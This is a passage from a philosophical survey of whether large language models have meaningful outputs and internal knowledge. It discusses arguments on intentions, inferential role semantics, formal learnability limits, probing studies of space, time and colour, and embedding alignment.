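Clever Hans, a horse famous in Germany in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, but he was responding to small movements that his questioners made without realising it. He failed when he couldn't see anyone who knew the answer, which convinced people that the movements explained his success. Titus's argument needs similar evidence from cases in which a model has to follow the content without familiar wording to guide it. Millière and Buckner provide some support, reporting that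 small changes in how a task is phrased sometimes make a model's performance collapse, but they also warn that a system can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

Without such evidence, the fact that statistics explain a model's output doesn't rule out an explanation in terms of meaning. Voltages explain why a pocket calculator displays 12 after someone enters 7 + 5, but so does the fact that it adds. "Statistics" is also a broad term, covering both how often "ice" occurs near "cold" and complicated regularities that exist in text only because ice melts when it warms up. A model that captured enough of these regularities might be hard to distinguish from one that knew something about ice.

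### Sentences without a speaker's intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, start from what gives a sentence its meaning when someone uses it. Their argument is:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if whatever produced it had certain kinds of intentions.
2. Language models cannot plausibly have those intentions.
3. Therefore, the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

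To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. But her sentence would be true if "bat" meant the sports equipment, which is how her listeners naturally take it. Only her intention seems able to make "bat" mean the animal here.

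Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to words that aren't ambiguous in English. Any string of letters could mean anything in some possible language, so something has to connect a speaker's use of it to one set of conventions. Speakers don't have to think about this. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and her intention to talk about the animal can simply consist in a thought containing the animal concept leading her to speak. They call such intentions implicit.

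Their case against implicit intentions in models rests partly on how models process text. Tokenization often splits words without regard to meaning. "Bat" gets the same vector whether it means the animal or the equipment. The same kind of network can also learn from proteins or brain scans, so they see nothing in the network that could mark its vectors as representing language. During training, the network learns only which tokens tend to follow which.

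The point about "bat" holds only for the vector that a model starts with, before attention adapts it to the sentence. The adapted vectors for the animal and the equipment might work like Sita's two concepts, even though both start from the same vector. The point about proteins is about a network's design before training, so it doesn't settle what training on language adds. Hattiangadi and Schoubye count an internal representation's role in causing speech as an implicit intention, so their second premise is partly an empirical claim, which researchers could test by changing a model's internal activity.

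A separate thought experiment doesn't depend on these details. Imagine a community that speaks English\*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the community's text had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on it would plausibly end up with the same weights and outputs as a model trained on our text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that a model's outputs don't depend on what the words in its training data mean.

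This story is harder to fill in than it looks. If "fire" meant water in English\* and nothing else changed, people who wrote mostly true things would rarely write "fire burns wood". To keep the statistics the same, either speakers of English\* would have to write falsehoods on an enormous scale, or the other words would have to change meaning too, so that the facts about the new subject matter had the same overall pattern as the facts about the old one. The thought experiment therefore supports the narrower conclusion that the pattern in a body of text may not determine which things its words stand for. Some philosophers answer that the pattern is itself a kind of meaning, and others that a model's words inherit their reference from the people who wrote the text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject both answers.

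They also explain why the outputs seem meaningful. Suppose an ant leaves a trail in the sand that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window". A reader who knew that an ant had made it would still naturally read it as a sentence, in effect pretending that a competent speaker of English wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result *ersatz* meaning. People read chatbot outputs in the same way. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot answers that a bat can, the reader takes "bat" to mean the animal, because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and obviously false. The pretence is worthwhile because it often leads to true beliefs.

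This explains how readers choose an interpretation, but not why the sentence is so often true on that interpretation. What an ant had traced in the sand would give Sita no reason to check the window. A chatbot's sentence about bats is better evidence, because the process that produced it depended on what many people had written about bats, and most of them were right. Something in the model therefore makes it more likely to produce strings that are true when we read them as English. Whatever does this is a candidate for knowledge, in the sense of having something right, and it would exist even if the outputs had no literal meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye acknowledge but do not try to answer the question of how people acquire knowledge by relying on a model that asserts nothing.

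### A model of text

Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, takes the word "model" literally and compares language models to maps and scientific models. He concludes that norms about how to use a map or model determine what it represents. Accuracy alone can't determine this, because a bad map of Lisbon is still a map of Lisbon. Individual users can't decide it either, because someone who used that map to find their way around Brussels would be misusing it.

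By this standard, he argues, a language model represents a class of appropriate text, not the world. If a model receives "Venus is a" and produces "planet", its output stands for the English word "planet", not for a kind of astronomical object. His first reason is that some tokens are meaningless fragments of words, which can stand for parts of words but not for parts of things. His second is that models learn from text rather than from observations of the world, and his third is that their makers call them models of language. The makers also decide what counts as appropriate. They filter out insults and sexual content, favour text that resembles trusted sources such as Wikipedia, and then train the model to be a helpful assistant. A person talking to a chatbot is therefore taking part in a fiction, in which the model suggests how an imaginary conversation might go. The text becomes real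 only when somebody adopts it, for example by sending a letter the model drafted.

Ruyant's conclusion is about what people may properly use a model to find out, not what the model contains. He accepts that models take in a great deal of factual information, such as a list of the planets and the fact that astronomers removed Pluto from it in 2006. He also counts factual constraints among those that determine whether a text is appropriate. A model that represents appropriate answers about the planets well must therefore get a lot right about the planets.

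Ruyant's standard could also come to support the opposite conclusion. Norms of use come from a model's makers, institutions and established practice. He considers it misuse to treat a chatbot's answers as statements about the world, and blames vendors for encouraging it. But if developers train models to answer accurately and people routinely rely on the answers, this use may become established practice, and it is unclear why it would still be misuse.

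## The view that meaning consists of relations among expressions

Most arguments that models have only expressions assume that words get their meaning from something outside language, such as hamburgers, coconuts or a speaker's intentions. Some philosophers and linguists instead hold that an expression's meaning is its place among other expressions, so text alone could contain everything that meaning requires. On this view, someone who has mastered how "apple" relates to "fruit", "tree", "pie" and other words knows what "apple" means, and a model would not need a further link from the word to a content.

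### What surrounds a word and what follows from it

According to the *distributional hypothesis*, which goes back to the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth in the 1950s, the contexts in which a word occurs determine its meaning. "Apple" often occurs near "peel", "orchard" and "pie", and "pear" can replace it in many sentences without making them odd. Language models learn such regularities when they give "couch" and "settee" similar vectors.

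*Inferential role semantics* instead holds that a word's meaning lies in the inferences involving sentences that contain it. From "This is an apple" we can infer "This is a fruit", and also that it isn't a pear. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) explains that some philosophers regard the first inference as incomplete without the premise that all apples are fruit. Wilfrid Sellars thought the inference was good without that premise. Such *material* inferences depend on words like "apple" and "fruit", not just on logical words like "all" and "not". Robert Brandom later built a theory of meaning on them.

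The two accounts can conflict. People peel, bake and buy both apples and pears, so the two words have similar distributions, but nothing can be both an apple and a pear. A system couldn't determine whether two words can apply to the same thing just from how similar their contexts are. It would need finer details of usage, such as people saying "That's not an apple, it's a pear".

Arai and Tsugawa argue that Brandom's theory fits language models better than the distributional one. Earlier systems gave each word a single vector, and researchers found that subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a result close to "queen". This arithmetic works less well with current models, whose vectors vary with the context. Models also learn to go from "apple" to "fruit" without anyone programming rules of logic, much as Sellars thought people do. Brandom explains reference through links between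 words, and Arai and Tsugawa find something similar in BERT, a language model from 2018. In "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy", one part of its attention mechanism connects "it" strongly to "that" and "pig". This shows that the model can use "pig" when it revises the vector for "it", though connecting two words is much less than making an inference.

### Do words need things to stand for?

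Many meaningful expressions refer to nothing. *Language Models Model Language* (Borchmann, 2025) gives "perpetual motion machine" and "king of San Francisco" as examples. It cites Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, who argued in 2022 that meaning doesn't require reference. Nobody has ever seen a perpetual motion machine, but people can explain what one would be and why it can't exist.

Examples like these refute the theory that a word's meaning is the thing it stands for, which Frege had already rejected. They don't show that a whole language could do without reference, because "motion", "machine" and "San Francisco" stand for something. Harnad's learner, who works out "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes", could learn "unicorn" in the same way. The examples are therefore compatible with his claim that some words must be linked to the world directly.

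Borchmann also says that to use "justice" correctly, a model needs only to master its relations to "fairness", "law", "crime" and thousands of other words. He takes his framework from the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as everything that people say and write. But Mańczak accepted that definitions have to stop somewhere, and that the meaning of certain words "must be taken as self-evident", just as mathematicians must leave some statements unproved. These words look very much like Harnad's starting set, and calling their meaning self-evident doesn't explain how a model could acquire it. Borchmann considers it irrelevant whether a model understands "justice" as a human does, since we use calculators without requiring them to understand as humans do. That may be a sensible way to judge a tool, but it doesn't settle whether the meaning of "justice" consists only of its relations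 to other words.

In *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, Havlík (2023) goes further and denies that any word needs a direct link to the world. Suppose someone points and says "This is a cat". The hearer sees one animal, but "cat" applies to countless animals that she has never seen, so the experience can't by itself determine what the word means. She also connects her representation of the word with her representation of the animal, rather than the word with the cat itself. Havlík concludes that pointing helps people coordinate their language with the world and with each other, but doesn't create meaning.

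Havlík finds meaning in the *corpus*, a connected body of text. A word gets its meaning from the sentences it occurs in, but understanding those sentences requires understanding their other words, which depend on further sentences, and so on. The smallest unit that can fix what its words mean is therefore a corpus large enough to be "semantically saturated", so that adding more text would not change the meaning of what it already contains. One objection is that "cat" means something to us even when we see it on its own. Havlík replies that we supply the word's most likely meaning from our experience of how people use it, so we never really take it out of the language.

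The argument about pointing shows that pointing isn't enough to determine what a word means, but not that it contributes nothing. A single sentence about cats doesn't determine what "cat" means either, and Havlík doesn't infer from this that sentences contribute nothing. If many sentences together can determine the meaning, many encounters with cats might be able to as well.

### If every link counts

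Suppose Ann learns that apple seeds can release cyanide. She can now infer from "This is an apple" that the thing contains poison. If all her inferences help to determine what her words mean, "apple" has changed its meaning for her, and so have "seed", "fruit" and every other word connected with them. Ben, who hasn't heard about the cyanide, now means something different by "apple" than Ann does, so they aren't disagreeing when he says "Apples contain no poison" and she denies it. On this theory, nobody could learn a fact about apples without changing what they mean by "apple", so we couldn't separate knowledge of the world from knowledge of the language.

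Defenders can reply that communication requires only similar meanings, and that almost all of Ann's and Ben's inferences about apples are the same. This reply works only if we can say which of Ann's words correspond to which of Ben's. We can roughly match their words by spelling if both speak English, but not if one speaks French.

The other possible answer is that only some links belong to the meaning. Havlík's idea of saturation fits this answer, since it allows text to grow without changing what the words mean. But he offers it as a theoretical description, not as a way to tell which additions change meaning.

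Arai and Tsugawa report that Jerry Fodor and Ernest LePore raised a related problem in 1991. Someone who believes that brown cows are dangerous will infer danger from "brown cow". If this inference were part of the phrase's meaning, that meaning couldn't come from "brown" and "cow" alone, because neither word has anything to do with danger. Yet people seem to understand new phrases by combining the meanings of their parts. Fodor and LePore concluded that the danger is a fact about cows and not part of the meaning.

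Arai and Tsugawa answer with the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that there is no sharp line between what is true because of meaning and what is true because of how the world is. They add that a language model learns "All bachelors are unmarried" and "Brown cows are dangerous" in exactly the same way. But children also hear both kinds of sentence without labels, so learning them in the same way doesn't show that they are the same kind of truth. Quine's argument is also a problem for defenders of inferential roles, who can't use a line between facts and meanings to exclude cyanide from the meaning of "apple" if there is no such line.

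### Seeing, biting and saying

Ned Block, who invented the Blockhead example, defended a version of inferential role semantics in which a word's role also included its connections to perception and action. On this view, part of the role of "This is an apple" is that people say it when they see an apple and may take a bite once they accept it. Brandom's theory also allows a role for perception. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge that a model trained only on text fits what Brandom calls hyper-inferentialism, a view that excludes perception and that he doesn't hold. They suggest that models that also take in images could fit his own version.

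Havlík replies that models use words appropriately without any such connections, so the connections can't be essential to language, even if they are useful to creatures that have to find food. His argument assumes that using words appropriately in conversation is enough for meaning. Searle would object that the man in the Chinese room also uses words appropriately, without understanding them.

Arai and Tsugawa also argue that models have no secure connection to the world, because people can change the training text at will. If developers replaced every "Apples are red" with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably come to believe it. A child whose family systematically lied to her about a country she had never visited could be misled in the same way, but that wouldn't show that children with honest families learn nothing about the country.

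A more basic doubt is whether models make inferences at all. "Apple" often occurs near "doctor" because of a proverb, but nothing about doctors follows from "This is an apple". A model might have learned only which sentences tend to occur together. Arai and Tsugawa reply that models learn material inferences from the way people use those inferences, but Brandom himself distinguishes what people do from what it would be correct to do. An artificial language makes this easier to investigate, because researchers know which of its inferences are correct.

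### What a learner could get from text

Bender and Koller acknowledged that some text contains clues to meaning. For example, programmers may write a test asserting that `x` equals 3 after a line that sets it to 3. Most such assertions are true, so they show which expressions have the same value. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a perfect learner could learn from these clues.

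Let $[\![e \mid \kappa]\!]$ be the value of the expression $e$ in the context $\kappa$, which is the text on either side of it. The learner may ask as often as it likes whether two expressions have the same value in a context:

$$\aleph(e, e' \mid \kappa) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } [\![e \mid \kappa]\!] = [\![e' \mid \kappa]\!] \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The learner must build a representation of each expression from the answers. A second program, which can't ask questions, then receives the representations of two expressions and a context, and must decide whether the expressions have the same value in that context. If the second program is always right, the learner has *emulated* the language's meaning. This is a generous test, since a real model can't choose what to ask and has to learn from whatever people happened to write.

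A language is *strongly transparent* if every expression has the same value wherever it can occur. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (Wu, Merrill and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a language of logical formulas built from T (true), F (false), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), ¬ (not) and brackets. The value of (T ∧ (¬F)) is T, whatever longer formula it is part of. English isn't strongly transparent, because words like "it" and "here" refer to different things in different sentences.

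Merrill and colleagues prove that a single procedure can emulate every strongly transparent language. The procedure goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and checks whether each has the same value as the target expression. It stops at the first match and uses that string's position in the order as the target's representation. For (T ∧ (¬F)) the first match is "T", and for (T ∧ F) it is "F". Two expressions have the same value exactly when the search stops at the same string, and since values never depend on context, the representation is correct in every context.

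The proof supports the relational view less than it may seem to. Suppose that T meant false, F meant true, ∧ meant "or" and ∨ meant "and". Every formula would then have the opposite value, but formulas that shared a value would still share one, so the learner would get the same answers to all its questions. It can work out which formulas have the same value, but not which are true. Someone who thinks that meaning consists only of relations can say that the learner is missing nothing, but anyone who thinks that "true" has to mean true will disagree. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning is about picking out things in the world, a system with access only to text can't understand it.

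They also prove that no procedure works for every language in a certain class where values depend on context. The programs in these languages check whether a number $n$ is less than a secret number $m$, which can be infinite. The learner has to decide in which contexts the check has the same value as "True". If $m$ is infinite, every test gives the answer "same", and the learner has to stop at some point. Suppose the largest $n$ it tried was 1,000. It would have got the same answers if $m$ had been 1,001, so its representations must be the same in both cases, and they will be wrong in one of them when $n$ is 1,001 or more.

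This result is about learning an unknown language from an infinite family with no mistakes allowed. A learner that knows $m$ has no difficulty, and if $n$ can't exceed some limit, a fairly small number of questions is enough. A human programmer who could only run the same tests would also fail. Merrill and colleagues suspect something similar holds for English, but say they haven't proved anything about natural languages. The result also doesn't mean that every language with context-dependent values is impossible to emulate.

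### Training models on formulas

Wu and colleagues tested whether real networks could learn the language of formulas. They trained two from scratch, each with about 87 million weights. One predicted the next symbol from left to right, like GPT-2, and the other filled in hidden symbols, like BERT. The training text was 819.2 million equations between formulas with the same value, such as (T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F). T and F never appeared alone on one side of an equation, so the text never stated a formula's value outright.

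The researchers then trained probes to predict whether two new formulas had the same value. One type of probe used a simple summary of the network's internal activity, and the other could learn which symbols to attend to. A third test used no probe. The researchers gave the network equations with a gap, such as "formula = (T ∧ …)", and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to T or F in the gap.

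They repeated all this with an altered language, in which (¬T) also turns every T in the bracket next to it into F. For example, ((¬T) ∨ (T ∧ T)) is true in the original language but false in the altered one. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50.

| Test | Left-to-right, original | Left-to-right, altered | Fill-in, original | Fill-in, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
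| Simple probe | 98.8 | 79.9 | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| Probe with attention | 100.0 | 82.5 | 63.8 | 49.7 |
| No probe | 97.0 | 91.1 | 95.4 | 50.4 |

The same probes scored about 50% on untrained networks, so the probes weren't just learning the task themselves. In the original language, the left-to-right network got almost everything right for formulas it had never seen. This is good evidence against the idea that training on text can produce only associations between strings that occur together. Its results were worse and less consistent in the altered language, though one failed run out of five pulled down the average for the probe with attention.

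The success depended on unusually orderly training text. For every equation a = b, the researchers also included b = a, a = a and b = b. When they left these out, accuracy with the simple probe fell to 50.5%. As they point out, people don't usually write statements like a = a, such as "corgis are corgis".

For English, Wu and colleagues used sentences about what people want or believe. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are true in the same circumstances. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" may not be, because she may not know that Gagarin was the first person in space. Probes on the largest GPT-2 and BERT models classified such pairs perfectly, but only because the probes could rely on verbs like "wants". When every sentence contained both a clause with a verb like "speaks" and a clause with a verb like "wants", the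 verbs no longer helped, and accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2 and 51.0% for BERT. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and BERT from 2018, and both are tiny by current standards, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

### What one utterance leaves open

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, define meaning as what a speaker intends on a particular occasion. Let $M$ be this meaning, $U$ the utterance and $C$ the context, which includes everything except the current utterance, even the earlier conversation. *Entropy*, written $H$, measures uncertainty. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains once someone has the utterance has two parts:

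$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

Knowing the context would clear up the second part for the hearer but not the first. In Mandarin, for example, a speaker can ask "Have chewing gum?" without saying who has it. After a dinner for two, the listener knows that the speaker means her, but she couldn't tell from the words alone.

Suppose that there are $|\mathcal{M}|$ possible meanings, and a system has to guess the right one from a representation of the utterance. Its probability $p$ of being right then satisfies

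$$p \leq 1 - \frac{H(M \mid U) - H_2(p)}{\log(|\mathcal{M}| - 1)}$$

where $H_2(p)$ is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. More training text can't raise this limit, because no representation of an utterance can contain more information about the meaning than the utterance itself does. A second theorem gives a similar limit for meanings that vary continuously, such as shades of colour, where a guess counts as right if it is close enough.

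The limit can be far above the accuracy any system could achieve. If an utterance always leaves two of twelve meanings equally likely, no system can be right more than half the time, but the formula gives a limit of about 87%.

Cheng and Cotterell tested six models with between 2 and 14 billion weights on 904,996 lines of Chinese television subtitles, about a fifth of which left out the pronoun. They estimated the limit at about 93%. A simple rule that read off the pronoun if present and otherwise guessed "I" got 85%, and the models did little better. In a second test, on 38,975 rounds of a game in which one player described a colour to another, all the models also stayed below the estimated limit. Since the theorems are proved, such tests can't really confirm them, but the subtitle test shows how little these models could recover about a missing pronoun from a single line.

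The theorems assume that speaker and listener share the context, that there is only one utterance, and that the system sees nothing else. The last assumption doesn't fit a chatbot, which normally receives the whole conversation. The earlier turns are then no longer part of the missing context, so the limit can only stay the same or rise. The theorems also apply to people. A native speaker of Mandarin who read "Have chewing gum?" on a slip of paper wouldn't know who was supposed to have the gum either, but that wouldn't show that she didn't understand the words.

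## The view that models hold knowledge in internal representations

Even if we accept that a model learns a great deal about how words are related, we can still ask what form that knowledge takes. One answer is that the knowledge is an internal structure, separate from the expressions the model receives and produces. On this view, a model that knows where Lyon is has an internal state that represents Lyon's position and contributes to every answer that depends on it, however the question is worded. Such a model could resemble S.A., who still knew who was arresting whom after he had lost the ability to put it into sentences.

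### What makes a state a representation

Machine learning researchers often call any pattern of internal activity a representation if it varies with some feature of the input. Philosophers usually require more, and Millière and Buckner describe two conditions on which philosophical theories of representation have largely converged. Under the *information condition*, an internal state must reliably carry information about what it represents. Under the *use condition*, the system must use this information to guide its behaviour, so that changing the state would change the behaviour in a way that fits what the state represents.

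A representation must also be able to be wrong. Suppose a state in a frog's brain occurs when a fly passes, but occasionally also when a bee does. If the state represented whatever causes it, it would represent flies or bees, and the frog could never mistake one for the other. To call its response to a bee a mistake, we need a reason to think the state is supposed to detect flies, and the usual reason is its history. If frogs with this state survived because it helped them catch flies, then detecting flies is its *function*, and it misrepresents when a bee sets it off.

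Millière and Buckner illustrate the tests with grammatical number. After "The key to the cabinets", a model should prefer "is" to "are", because the subject, "key", is singular. If a probe can detect the subject's number in the model's activity, the activity meets the information condition. If erasing the number makes the model worse at matching verbs to their subjects, as Lasri and colleagues found, the activity also meets the use condition.

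Suppose that an unaltered model continues with "are". It may have represented the subject as plural, or it may have represented the number correctly and gone wrong at a later step. If the probe classifies the state as singular, the mistake probably came later. If the probe classifies it as plural, researchers can shift the state to singular and run the model again. If the model then gives "is" a higher probability than "are", that is good evidence that it had misrepresented the subject's number and that this caused the mistake.

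Millière and Buckner point out that this test takes for granted what the state is supposed to track. That assumption is easy to justify for grammatical number, because training rewards a model for predicting the right verb, and keeping track of the subject helps it do so. But number is a feature of sentences, so a model could represent it perfectly without knowing anything about keys or cabinets.

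Probes can also mislead. Millière and Buckner cite work by Levinstein and Herrmann on probes meant to detect whether a model's internal activity marked a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements they were trained on. They had apparently learned to detect a property that usually accompanies truth, such as being a simple affirmative sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

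### Colours, places and dates

Colour is a good test case because a model trained only on text has never seen any. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, examined whether such models' vectors for colour words stood in the same relations as the colours people perceive, for example whether "orange" was closer to "red" than to "blue". Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, report that the two patterns matched to some degree. Abdou and colleagues thought a complete match was unlikely, because many things besides perception influence how people use colour words.

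An experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022), which Goldstein and Levinstein also describe, shows that a model can use the match, even though it might reflect only how people write about colours. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, a text-only model, examples that paired the names of reds with the three numbers a screen uses to mix them. GPT-3 could then name blues from their numbers. Since the web contains many tables of colour codes, they also rotated the whole system of codes to check that the model wasn't just recalling a table. In a similar test, GPT-3 had to give the direction of a single 1 in a grid of 0s. After examples of only north and east, it could also recognise south and west.

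Harnad argues that a learner needs some words with a direct link to the world. If a model already represents the relations among colours or directions, linking a few of the words for them to the world may be enough to link the rest.

For places and dates, Gurnee and Tegmark used probes. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), they ran names through Llama-2 models with between 7 and 70 billion weights and recorded the activity at the last token of each name. For one layer, let $A$ be a table with a row of activity for each place, and let $Y$ contain the places' true latitudes and longitudes. The probe is the set of weights $\hat{W}$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

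$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \; \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2$$

The first term is the total squared error in the predicted coordinates. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit patterns that hold only for the places in the training set. The probe only multiplies the activity by fixed weights and adds up the results, so it has little capacity to derive the geography itself.

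Goldstein and Levinstein reproduce plots in which the probe's predictions closely match the real locations of places and dates of events that it wasn't trained on. They also report that the same representation of space covered both cities and landmarks, that it persisted when the prompt changed, and that the activity of some single units in the network reliably varied with position or date.

A model could learn a rough map from ordinary usage because people mention neighbouring places together, but it would still have geographic information, since people's usage has this pattern partly because of where the places are. A more serious doubt is that an accurate probe can't show whether a model uses the coordinates when someone asks how to get from Lyon to Paris. Vafa and colleagues (2024) tested models on navigation, games and logic puzzles, and found that they could do well on existing tests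 even though their internal models varied in coherence. Millière and Buckner consider a network trained on a board game the best example of a model that uses an internal map, and say it is more controversial whether ordinary language models use internal maps of real-world structures.

Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment that resembles the earlier example of a network that learns from tide tables without any mention of the moon. Shai and colleagues (2024) trained networks of the same type as language models on sequences of symbols produced by a process with hidden states. The networks received only the symbols, but their internal activity came to carry information about how probable each hidden state was, arranged in the geometric pattern that theory predicts for an ideal observer. It also carried information about the future beyond the next symbol. This is strong evidence that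 predicting symbols can lead a network to represent what produces them, although the process was far simpler than the one that produces human writing.

### Matching words without a dictionary

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues that a model's internal structure can also give its words reference. He sorts existing views by whether they grant models inferential meaning and by how they explain reference, if they accept it. A model's words might refer because of its internal structure, because of outside causes such as the people who wrote its training text, or, in chatbots only, because of learning from human feedback. These options can be combined in sixteen ways, but he finds that people have defended only five. Some hold that models have no meaning, and others that they have only inferential meaning. The other three views add reference to inferential meaning,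 each with a different explanation. Søgaard defends a sixth view, on which both internal structure and outside causes contribute.

He suspects that those who deny models any meaning really agree with those who grant them inferential meaning. Anyone who denied models inferential meaning too would have to say that they have memorised every inference they get right, which they are too small to do.

His argument for reference concerns *embeddings*, the vectors that a model uses for words or longer texts. Suppose that the embeddings for "dog", "cat" and "car" in an English model lie at these invented distances from each other:

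| | dog | cat | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| cat | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| car | 7 | 6 | 0 |

Suppose "dog" and "cat" are 2 apart in an English model, "dog" and "car" 7, and "cat" and "car" 6, and a German model has the same distances between "Hund", "Katze" and "Auto". A program can translate the words using these distances alone. "Auto" must be "car" because only those words have distances of 6 and 7, and "Hund" must be "dog" because only those have distances of 2 and 7. Real embeddings have far more dimensions and match only roughly, so programs look for the transformation that best fits one set of vectors to the other. Researchers have extracted dictionaries this way without giving the program any translated pairs. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only grammar or inferential roles.

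This would help with the last section's problem of matching Ann's words with Ben's if one of them speaks French. But being able to extract a dictionary seems compatible with the view that Søgaard wants to refute. The program found "Hund" using only distances between words, and defenders of inferential roles say meaning consists of just this sort of relation. English and German speakers make similar inferences about dogs, so the two networks of inferences should look alike.

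Søgaard has better evidence from outside language. Researchers have also found simple transformations that map a language model's vectors onto those of image-processing systems, or onto recordings of brain activity. This means a model's words correspond to something other than more words. He still claims only *weak* reference, which is reference to some representation of the world, such as a system's representation of images. *Strong* reference is to the world itself. Researchers find and apply the transformation, and if the model itself does not use it, the match satisfies the information condition but not the use condition.

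How easily separately trained models can be matched is partly an open question. Søgaard cites *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that models with different designs arrange their embeddings in very similar ways. For the same claim, he cites a 2018 paper he wrote with Hartmann and Kementchedjhieva, *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?* But that title suggests that even two sets of embeddings for the same language may be difficult to match without some paired words to start from.

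### Newman's objection

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman objected to accounts of knowledge that rely on structure alone. We can define a relation on a spoon, a hat and a brick so that the spoon and the hat are "2 apart", the spoon and the brick "7 apart", and the hat and the brick "6 apart". These objects then have the same structure as the embeddings for "dog", "cat" and "car". Any three things can have this structure if we are free to choose the relation, so sharing a structure with dogs, cats and cars can't be what makes the embeddings about them.

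Søgaard replies that we aren't free to choose the relations. The relation between embeddings is a fixed measure based on the angle between vectors, and what he calls a world model must include relations that people recognise, such as distance in space or time, or one thing being a kind of another. The fixed measure restricts only the model's side of the match, but requiring recognisable relations does exclude the spoon, the hat and the brick.

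It doesn't exclude everything, since ordinary relations can also fit in more than one way. If we turn a compass by ninety degrees, north, east, south and west keep all their relations to one another. Patel and Pavlick also gave GPT-3 grids in which the directions were rotated, and it quickly picked up the new system from examples. This shows that the model grasped the structure, but that the examples, not the structure, determined which way was north. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone may leave open what a state refers to, and think it has to be combined with other conditions.

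The philosopher Nicholas Shea requires that the system exploit the correspondence and that the correspondence directly explain the system's success. A walker may use the distances between marks on a map to decide how far to go, and she arrives because those distances match the distances between villages. Some arrangement of spoons could match the map equally well, but that match would not help her arrive.

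Søgaard thinks language models meet this standard. They use the relations between their vectors to draw analogies, for example, and several studies have found that models perform better when their structure more closely resembles that of databases of facts or models for other languages. The second point is only a correlation, since better training could improve both. Stronger evidence would come from disturbing only the correspondence in one model and seeing whether the model got worse. Frances Egan has a different worry about Shea's theory. Which correspondence most directly explains a success seems to depend partly on which explanation we find simplest, and what a state represents shouldn't depend on that.

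### One cause for many sentences

The use condition requires a state to guide behaviour, but doesn't specify how widely. A model might have one state that guides everything it writes about the Eiffel Tower, or a separate one for each sentence it has learned. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that only the single state would be tacit knowledge, in a sense she takes from the philosopher Martin Davies.

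Imagine a network that completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin". Davies set three conditions for crediting such a network with tacit knowledge of where the sights are:

1. Its inputs and outputs have meanings.
2. A single mechanism produces all its answers about the Eiffel Tower, and another produces all its answers about the Brandenburg Gate.
3. All inputs about the Eiffel Tower share some property that sends them to the right mechanism.

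A network that had memorised every sentence separately, rather like Blockhead, could give the same answers as one that used a shared mechanism. An intervention would distinguish them, because altering a shared mechanism should change all the answers about the tower, while altering one memorised pair should change only one.

Davies thought that neural networks fail the third condition, because the pattern of activity for a word varies with its context. "Coffee" produces one pattern in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the patterns only need to be similar enough for the network to process them in the same way. Her main evidence is an experiment in which researchers edited an early language model to change where it located the Eiffel Tower, and its answers to differently worded prompts usually changed too. She calls this evidence preliminary,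 since some edits did not carry over to other wordings and some affected unrelated answers.

A shared mechanism of this kind is close to knowledge in this report's sense, because it stays the same when the wording changes. Budding sets aside whether it is knowledge in the ordinary sense, which may require beliefs and concepts. She considers the first condition met because people conventionally take the words to refer to something. Searle could accept her account of the mechanisms and still object that this convention belongs to the people who read the output, not to the network.

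### Representations and beliefs

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have robust representations of the world, but leave open whether they have beliefs. They consider information, use and structure, as well as whether a model's states take part in reasoning like ours and whether those states result from a process of selection.

Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment on reasoning in which Musker and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT-4 short stories about objects that might count as mops. The stories varied why someone had made the object, its physical structure, what the user wanted and what the user did with it. Changing any of these for the worse made GPT-4 less inclined to call the object a mop. Physical structure and use mattered more than why the object was made, as they do for people. Musker and Pavlick were reluctant to conclude that GPT-4 had an internal model of how mops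 work, since they had seen only its answers. Goldstein and Levinstein are more willing to draw that conclusion, because studies of other language models have found such internal structure.

As for selection, they compare training with evolution. Changes to the weights that reduce errors tend to last, much as useful traits do. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while training adjusts weights in the direction that reduces errors.

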